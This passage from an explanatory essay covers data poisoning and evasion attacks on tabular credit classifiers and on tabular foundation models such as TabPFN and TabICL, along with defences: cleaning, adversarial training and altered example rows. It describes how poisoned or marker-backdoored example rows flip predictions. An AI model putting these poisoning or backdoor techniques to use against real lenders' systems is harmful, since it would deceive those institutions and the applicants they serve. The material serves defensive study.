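| The same, incomes capped at 20,000 | 3,636 | incomes above 3,818 | 79% |

The poisoned classifier approves almost every applicant because the fictitious rows led it to associate default with high income. Capping incomes at 20,000 repairs most of the damage without identifying any of the fictitious loans, and deleting every row with an income above 20,000 would repair all of it.

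A careful poisoner would choose less conspicuous values. If the stated incomes were 6,000, all 50 rows would pass the check, but the threshold would move only to about 3,180 and accuracy would fall by less than one point. The check therefore limits the harm these rows can do to this classifier, even though it catches none of them. It would do nothing against the broker, because the rows for form A looked entirely ordinary.

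A lender can also replace the averages with medians, which changes the learning algorithm but leaves the poisoned data in the table. The threshold then stays near 3,050 even with the extreme incomes, and accuracy remains 89 percent.

### What cleaning throws away

To clean a table automatically, a lender needs rules that good rows satisfy. *Auto-Test*, a method from the same ACM collection, uses large sets of tables to infer rules about what kind of value belongs in a column. It can then apply these rules to a new table without an expert writing any for it.

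When most rows are genuine, even a few mistakes per hundred rows matter in learned rules. The rules learned for the table of bank customers rejected 11.7 percent of genuine rows and 75.1 percent of broken ones. Suppose a bank used rules with the same error rates to clean 10,000 rows, of which 500 were poisoned. It would delete about 376 poisoned rows and 1,112 genuine ones. The share of poisoned rows would fall from 5 to 1.5 percent, but three quarters of the deleted rows would be genuine.

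Losing 12 percent of a large table would do little harm if the losses were random, but rules learned from typical rows tend to reject unusual ones. In a table with only 50 genuine frauds, the frauds may well be the most unusual rows. A bank that deletes 20 of them has less information about fraud, and the cleaning may reduce accuracy more than the poison did. The bank should have someone check flagged rows from the rare class before deleting them.

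Correcting a row keeps more information than deleting it, but the bank has to know which value is wrong. If a loan of 10,000 has a term of 60 months and an instalment of 332, either the term should be 36 months or the instalment should be 222. Both corrections change one value and satisfy the instalment formula. If the poisoner altered the term and the bank recalculates the instalment, the bank replaces an obvious error with a plausible one that will pass later checks.

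### Training on poisoned rows

A lender that can't find the poisoned examples can try to train an accurate classifier despite them. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) study what they call delusive attacks, in which the poisoner slightly changes the features of correctly labelled training examples. Checking the labels won't reveal such an attack, since every label is correct.

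The lender with the audited credit file is easy to attack. If a poisoner shifts every behavioural column in the lender's training table by 0.2 towards the wrong class, the centres of the two classes swap places. A classifier that learns from the average of these columns then learns the reverse of the true relationship between that average and the class. It classifies 99.9 percent of the poisoned rows correctly, but only 0.1 percent of new applicants.

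Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 prevents this because it gives the behavioural columns no weight, as it did on unpoisoned rows, so the classifier relies on the credit file. Tao and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy lost to delusive attacks.

They also prove a general guarantee. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean rows and $\tilde P$ the poisoned one, in which the poisoner has moved each row by at most $\delta$. Write $R_\varepsilon(f;P)$ for the robust error of a classifier $f$ on $P$ against an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$, so that $R_0$ is the ordinary error. Then

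$$R_0(f;P) \;\le\; R_\delta(f;\tilde P).$$

Each clean row lies within $\delta$ of its poisoned version, so a classifier $f$ that gives the right label to everything within $\delta$ of the poisoned row also labels the clean row correctly. The clean error therefore can't exceed the adversarial error on the poisoned data, which adversarial training makes small.

The argument extends to a lender that expects evasion as well as poisoning. An attacker who moves a clean row by up to $\varepsilon$ ends up at most $\varepsilon + \delta$ from its poisoned version, by the triangle inequality, so

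$$R_\varepsilon(f;P) \;\le\; R_{\varepsilon+\delta}(f;\tilde P).$$

For this guarantee, the training budget has to cover the poisoned changes in the training data plus the changes an attacker can make at prediction time. The extra budget for the poison can lower clean accuracy, because it makes the learner drop columns that a weaker attacker at prediction time couldn't have neutralised. Deleting the poison, where possible, avoids this loss.

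Both inequalities are useful only if their right-hand sides can be small, and a poisoner can try to prevent that. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023) disputes the consensus that poisoning can do little harm to an adversarially trained model whose training budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. Its attack induces "entangled features", which make the training data less useful with or without adversarial training. The experiments use CIFAR-10 photographs.

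A table with one column illustrates how this could work. Suppose all good applicants have a credit score of 10, all bad ones have a score of 4, and the poisoner can change each score by 2. Moving the groups towards each other puts them at 8 and 6. The attacker in adversarial training with a budget of 2 can then turn either score into the other, so no classifier can do better than chance against this attacker if the groups are equally large. The inequality still holds, but it only guarantees that the clean error is at most 50 percent. On the original scores, a threshold of 7 would have labelled everybody correctly, even after a shift of 2.

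In this example, ordinary training on the poisoned scores would have found that threshold, because a score of 8 is still above a score of 6. The poison succeeds only in combination with the training budget. For adversarial training to separate the groups perfectly here, the original distance between them must exceed twice the poison budget plus twice the training budget. With both budgets at 2, the distance must exceed 8, but it is 6. A lender whose classes lie close together therefore can't count on adversarial training to neutralise poison.

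Paracha (2026) combines cleaning with adversarial training in a defence called SecureLearn, which doesn't require knowing the poisoner's method. One attack in the same work exploits how models respond to outliers, as the incomes of 100,000 did. Paracha reports that SecureLearn improved the security and robustness of several kinds of multiclass model, including decision trees and random forests. The combination makes sense for tables, because cleaning removes the large changes and leaves smaller ones, which a moderate training budget can cover.

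### A column from another table

The limit on data-side defences applies when the classifier uses the same columns as before. If the lender joins a column from another table, both in training and at prediction time, each application contains more information, which can move the accuracy–robustness frontier.

Suppose the tax office lets the lender check whether each applicant's income and business are as stated, and the answer is "yes" for all B applicants and "no" for all A and C applicants. The lender joins these answers to its data as a new column. A cheating A applicant can still copy everything on form B, but the new column will show "no". If the lender approves form B only with a "yes", no A or C applicant can get a loan and every honest B applicant still gets one, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100 percent. Before the join, no classifier with 100 percent clean accuracy could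 have more than 60 percent robust accuracy.

The column doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it shows "yes" for 90 percent of B applicants and 10 percent of A and C applicants.

| Policy for form B | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve always | 100% | 60% |
| Approve only with a "yes" | 98% | 94% |
| Refuse always | 80% | 80% |

Giving up two points of clean accuracy now raises robust accuracy by 34 points. Refusing form B altogether used to be the most robust policy, but it now has lower clean and robust accuracy than using the column.

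Adding a column cannot lower the frontier, because a classifier can always be built without it. But a trained classifier may still use the column, and the lender with the audited credit file lost almost all its robust accuracy after ordinary training on the behavioural columns. How much a new column helps under attack depends on how hard it is to forge.

Methods for enriching tables select columns by other criteria. *Enriching Relations with Additional Attributes* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) adds columns from a graph of linked facts to help decide which records refer to the same person or thing. The method matches each row to its counterpart in the graph, then learns by trial and error to choose attributes that differ from the existing columns, have few missing values and reduce both false matches and missed ones. Adding five columns raised accuracy by more than 15.4 percentage points,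 and by as much as 33. *Graph-Based Feature Augmentation for Predictive Tasks on Relational Datasets* (2025) splits tables into groups of related columns, links their rows in a weighted graph and uses a graph neural network to decide which features to add. It outperformed existing methods on ten datasets.

These are gains in clean accuracy. To make such a method useful against attackers, one would add the difficulty of forging each column to the selection criteria. Judged by clean accuracy alone, a self-declared employer column that perfectly distinguishes B from A and C would look better than the tax office's imperfect answer. But if applicants can copy the employer's name along with the rest of form B, the column does not change the lender's frontier.

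A column calculated from existing ones can't move the frontier either, because any classifier could do the same calculation itself. Only information from outside the existing columns can raise it. A calculated column may still bring a poorly trained model closer to the frontier. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) takes this approach with images, giving the classifier simple features that small changes to the picture are unlikely to affect, such as the colour and shape of a road sign. Standard classifiers don't learn to prioritise these features. For a table, a lender might add the ratio of instalment to verified income.

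The join also has to be secure. The lender looks up the tax record by a key, such as the applicant's tax number. An applicant who can enter someone else's number gets that person's "yes", so the column is no harder to forge than the number. The redirected employer keys in the linked tables exploit the same weakness. The lender should check that the key belongs to the applicant, which may take less work than verifying every fact the key leads to.

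Applicants can also exploit missing values. Suppose the perfect version of the tax column is available for only three quarters of B applicants, and anyone can withhold consent to the lookup. A and C applicants will then withhold consent and submit form B with the tax column blank. If the lender approves blanks, clean accuracy is 100 percent but robust accuracy falls back to 60 percent. If it refuses them, it wrongly refuses the 5 percent of applicants who are honest Bs without a record, and both accuracies are 95 percent. Making the lookup compulsory wouldn't help those 5 percent, but it would let the lender distinguish people who have no record from people who are hiding one.

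## Defending a pretrained table model by changing its example rows

A change to a training table normally has no effect until someone retrains the classifier. Developers train a table foundation model only once, on a very large number of tables. A lender then gives it labelled example rows and a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label without any change to its weights. The examples act as its training data, so replacing some of them is a purely data-side defence.

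One such model is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. The company's paper *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes pretraining only on synthetic tables. The first version worked well with up to 1,000 example rows, the second with up to 10,000 and the third with up to a million.

### How examples become a prediction

TabPFN-3 turns each row into a list of numbers and compares the new row with the examples. In the last step, each example $n$ gets a share $\alpha_n$ of a vote, and the shares add up to 1. The probability of a label is the total share of the examples that carry it:

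$$\Pr(\ell \mid x) = \sum_{n:\; y_n = \ell} \alpha_n(x)$$

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFNv2 behaves much as if its examples voted on the label, though it has no explicit vote. When they gave every example equal weight in one late layer, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent. TabICLv2, from a different family of models, behaves as if it averaged the examples of each class and picked the class with the nearest average.

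A single example can decide a prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested TabICLv2 and a newer TabPFN model, TabPFN-3.5, with up to 2,400 examples from each of 30 tables. Replacing one example with an exact copy of the row being classified, but with the wrong label, overturned 65 percent of TabPFN's correct predictions and 53 percent of TabICL's. A copy with the right label corrected 84 percent of TabPFN's wrong predictions and 79 percent of TabICL's.

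When TabPFN's prediction flipped, the false copy held only 31 percent of the vote on average. But the vote share of genuine examples with the wrong label rose from 11 to 45 percent, so adding one example also changes how much weight the others get. Conventional models can be just as sensitive. Adding the same false copy and retraining flipped 99 percent of a random forest's correct predictions, but only 2 percent of a logistic regression's.

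### Swapping in altered rows

Suppose a lender's model uses only stated income, and the weight of an example's vote halves with every 200 of distance from the new row. The lender has two examples of unpaid loans, at incomes of 2,000 and 2,400, and two of repaid loans, at 3,200 and 3,600, so the model approves anyone who states an income above 2,800. An applicant who earns 2,400 and would not repay can claim 3,000 and get a loan, because the repaid examples then hold 80 percent of the vote.

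The lender now raises the incomes in both unpaid examples by 600, to 2,600 and 3,000, and keeps their labels. The threshold rises to 3,100, so the lender rejects the cheat who claims 3,000. It also rejects honest good applicants who earn between 2,800 and 3,100.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, automate this defence. They start from the minimax problem of adversarial training, but let the defender adjust the example rows $X'$ and hold the weights $\theta$ fixed:

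$$\min_{X'}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(h_\theta(x' \mid X', Y),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the model and $Y$ holds the examples' labels, which never change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the examples into five parts.
2. Attack rows in one part while the other four serve as the model's examples.
3. Put the altered rows in place of the originals, with the original labels.
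4. Do the same for the other parts, then split again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the unaltered row, so changes don't pile up over the rounds.

This procedure inserts rows that fool the model, since these should help against similar attacks, but it doesn't solve the minimisation directly. Djilani and colleagues prove that it converges, but they assume that each replacement lowers the average loss under attack. A lender would mainly want to know whether that assumption holds.

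### Results on four tables

The experiments covered two models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the credit, phishing and intensive-care tables from TabularBench and on HELOC, a table of homeowners' credit histories. Each model received at most 10,000 examples. The attacker knew the weights and the examples, used the constraint-aware attack CAA, and could move a row by a distance of up to 0.5. The defence was designed for moves of up to 0.3.

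Without a defence, both models were easy to fool. On the credit table, TabPFNv2 rejected 9.0 percent of bad loans under attack and TabICL 10.2 percent. XGBoost did about as badly, at 10.3 percent, while a random forest rejected 27.5 percent and STG 52.6 percent.

The published robust accuracy is again measured only on the class that the attacker wants to disguise. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores by weighting both classes equally and assuming that the attacker alters only rows of the class being disguised.

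| Table | Model | Target class caught under attack, before and after defence | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabPFNv2 | 9.0% → 41.2% | 65.1% → 65.0% | 40% → 55% |
| Credit | TabICL | 10.2% → 39.6% | 65.3% → 65.2% | 40% → 55% |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 25.2% → 69.4% | 96.4% → 95.3% | 61% → 82% |
| Phishing | TabICL | 20.2% → 75.6% | 96.4% → 95.7% | 58% → 85% |
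| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 30.8% → 51.5% | 78.9% → 78.7% | 59% → 69% |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 30.5% → 54.7% | 79.9% → 79.1% | 57% → 68% |
| HELOC | TabPFNv2 | 0.3% → 35.4% | 71.8% → 70.6% | 35% → 51% |
| HELOC | TabICL | 10.9% → 40.8% | 70.7% → 70.2% | 41% → 54% |

Clean accuracy falls in every case, by little more than a point at most, while robust accuracy rises by 10 to 27 points. On the credit and HELOC tables, the defended models do only slightly better under attack than the 50 percent a model would score by giving every row the same label.

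The size of the gain also depends on how accuracy is measured. On the intensive-care table, the defence raised TabICL's false alarms from about 16 to 18 percent of the patients who survived. Survivors make up 91 percent of the table, so accuracy over all rows fell from 83.6 to 81.5 percent. Under attack, TabICL identified more of the deaths, but this barely offset the additional false alarms, and robust accuracy over all rows stayed at about 80 percent.

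### Against conventional networks

On the phishing table, TabICL with altered example rows has 95.7 percent clean accuracy and 85 percent robust accuracy. VIME, one of the best adversarially trained networks in TabularBench, has 92.5 percent and 81 percent. TabICL is better on both measures, so VIME did not have the best achievable tradeoff between them.

On the credit table, however, adversarially trained RLN is more robust than the defended TabPFNv2. With both classes weighted equally, both models have about 65 percent clean accuracy, but RLN has 62 percent robust accuracy and TabPFNv2 has 55 percent. On the intensive-care table under attack, adversarially trained RLN and TabTransformer each identify over 10 percentage points more of the dying patients than either pretrained model does.

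The number of rows may explain part of this. The conventional networks trained on about 915,000 loans, whereas the pretrained models used only 10,000 as examples. On the phishing table, the pretrained models can use the whole training set as examples. But when Djilani and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000 for the undefended models, TabICL's robustness on the credit table hardly changed and TabPFNv2's got worse, so more examples might not close the gap.

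Djilani and colleagues argue that their defence is more consistent than adversarial training of conventional networks, and their results support this. None of their defended models collapsed as STG and TabNet did on the credit table. On HELOC, both pretrained models caught more of the target class under attack than the best conventional network, which caught 24.5 percent. This comparison excludes TabNet, which put every row in that class.

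### What fixed weights allow

No choice of example rows can take a model past the accuracy–robustness frontier. Because the weights are fixed, the lender is also limited to classifiers that the model can produce from some set of examples.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied this limit for a simplified version of these models and for tables with two bell-shaped classes. If $\mu_i$ is the centre of column $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its variance, and the columns are independent, the most accurate classifier multiplies each column by $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. The most robust one multiplies it by

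$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. It therefore relies less on weak columns whose small variance makes them informative.

Suppose one column has centre 1 and variance 1, and another has centre 0.2 and variance 0.04. An attacker can move a row by a total distance of 0.54, which makes $\tau$ equal to 1. The most accurate classifier then has 92 percent clean accuracy and 30 percent robust accuracy, while the most robust one has 86 percent clean accuracy and 69 percent robust accuracy.

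Kumano proves that an ordinarily pretrained model with unaltered examples stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible robust error, however many examples it gets. This holds unless the attacker has no budget or the table's informative columns all have the same variance. An adversarially pretrained model approaches the lowest robust error with unaltered examples alone, but it can lose clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

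The theorem doesn't cover altered examples, and in a favourable case altering them is enough to produce the most robust classifier without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model fits the most accurate linear classifier to whatever examples it gets. The lender adds random noise with variance $\tau$ to every column of the examples, but not to the new rows. The centres stay the same and each variance becomes $\lambda_i + \tau$, so with enough examples the model fits the most robust classifier. A real pretrained model may handle such noisy examples less well.

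Djilani and colleagues also tried changing the weights through adversarial fine-tuning. This raised the share of bad loans that TabPFNv2 refused under attack only from 9.0 to 12.0 percent, compared with 41.2 percent when they altered the examples. But they used an initial learning rate of one millionth, so fine-tuning may have barely changed the weights. In Kumano's experiments on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 24 to 62 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 78 to 75 percent. It is therefore too early to conclude that changing examples works better than changing weights.

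Altered examples are easier to update than a fine-tuned model when attackers change their methods. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, build examples by simulating applicants who choose the change with the largest net benefit to them. In a test with spam emails and simulated manipulation, the time and data needed for fine-tuning rose quickly as manipulation became more frequent, while changing the examples still took much less of both. They report better predictions on manipulated rows and strong accuracy on unmanipulated ones.

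Lv and colleagues also present a proof that a model pretrained without manipulated tables has an error that no number of examples can remove. As stated, their result covers every estimation method, which is too broad. For instance, the average income reported in a sample of applicants gets closer to the average reported by all applicants as rows are added, even if applicants exaggerate. The result can hold only for models whose answers stay within what their pretraining tables allow.

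### How strong the attacks were

The defence depends heavily on the attack that produces the altered rows. Djilani and colleagues also built example rows with CAPGD, the quick gradient-based half of CAA. With these rows, TabPFNv2 caught 94.7 percent of phishing sites under CAPGD but only 25.9 percent under full CAA, almost the same as with no defence. On the credit table, the CAPGD rows also lowered the share of bad loans the model refused when there was no attack, from 59.7 to 55.8 percent.

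A stronger attack than CAA might reduce the gains in the main results. The main tests used 100 rounds of search. For the undefended models on the phishing table, lengthening the attack's search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the share of phishing sites they caught.

An attacker can also alter rows until they fool a different model and then submit them to the pretrained one. On the credit table, TabICL refused only 8.8 percent of bad loans when the rows had been altered to fool VIME, slightly fewer than under the direct attack. Djilani and colleagues report such transfers only for undefended models. This gap matters because a model can resist direct attacks and still be fooled by transferred rows, as Scholten (2026) shows in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*. On a breast cancer table, TabPFN withstood direct gradient attacks much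 better than logistic regression and support vector machines did, but rows altered to fool those two models fooled TabPFN almost every time. The same happened on some, but not all, of four other tables.

Djilani and colleagues varied the attack between runs but not the example rows, so their results don't show how much would change with another sample of 10,000 loans. Newer versions of both models now exist. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 on two tables of network traffic. On one of them, an attack changed up to 54 percentage points more of the model's correct predictions than random noise of the same size did, compared with up to 52 points for XGBoost. They tested no defences and enforced no integrity constraints, so some of the altered rows may describe impossible traffic.

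Nassiri and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the examples themselves. They changed 10 of 2,000 examples by adding an artificial marker and the label "benign". TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL then accepted at least 96 percent of malicious rows that carried the same marker, and their clean accuracy barely fell. A lender that defends its model through the examples must therefore control who can write to the table they come from.
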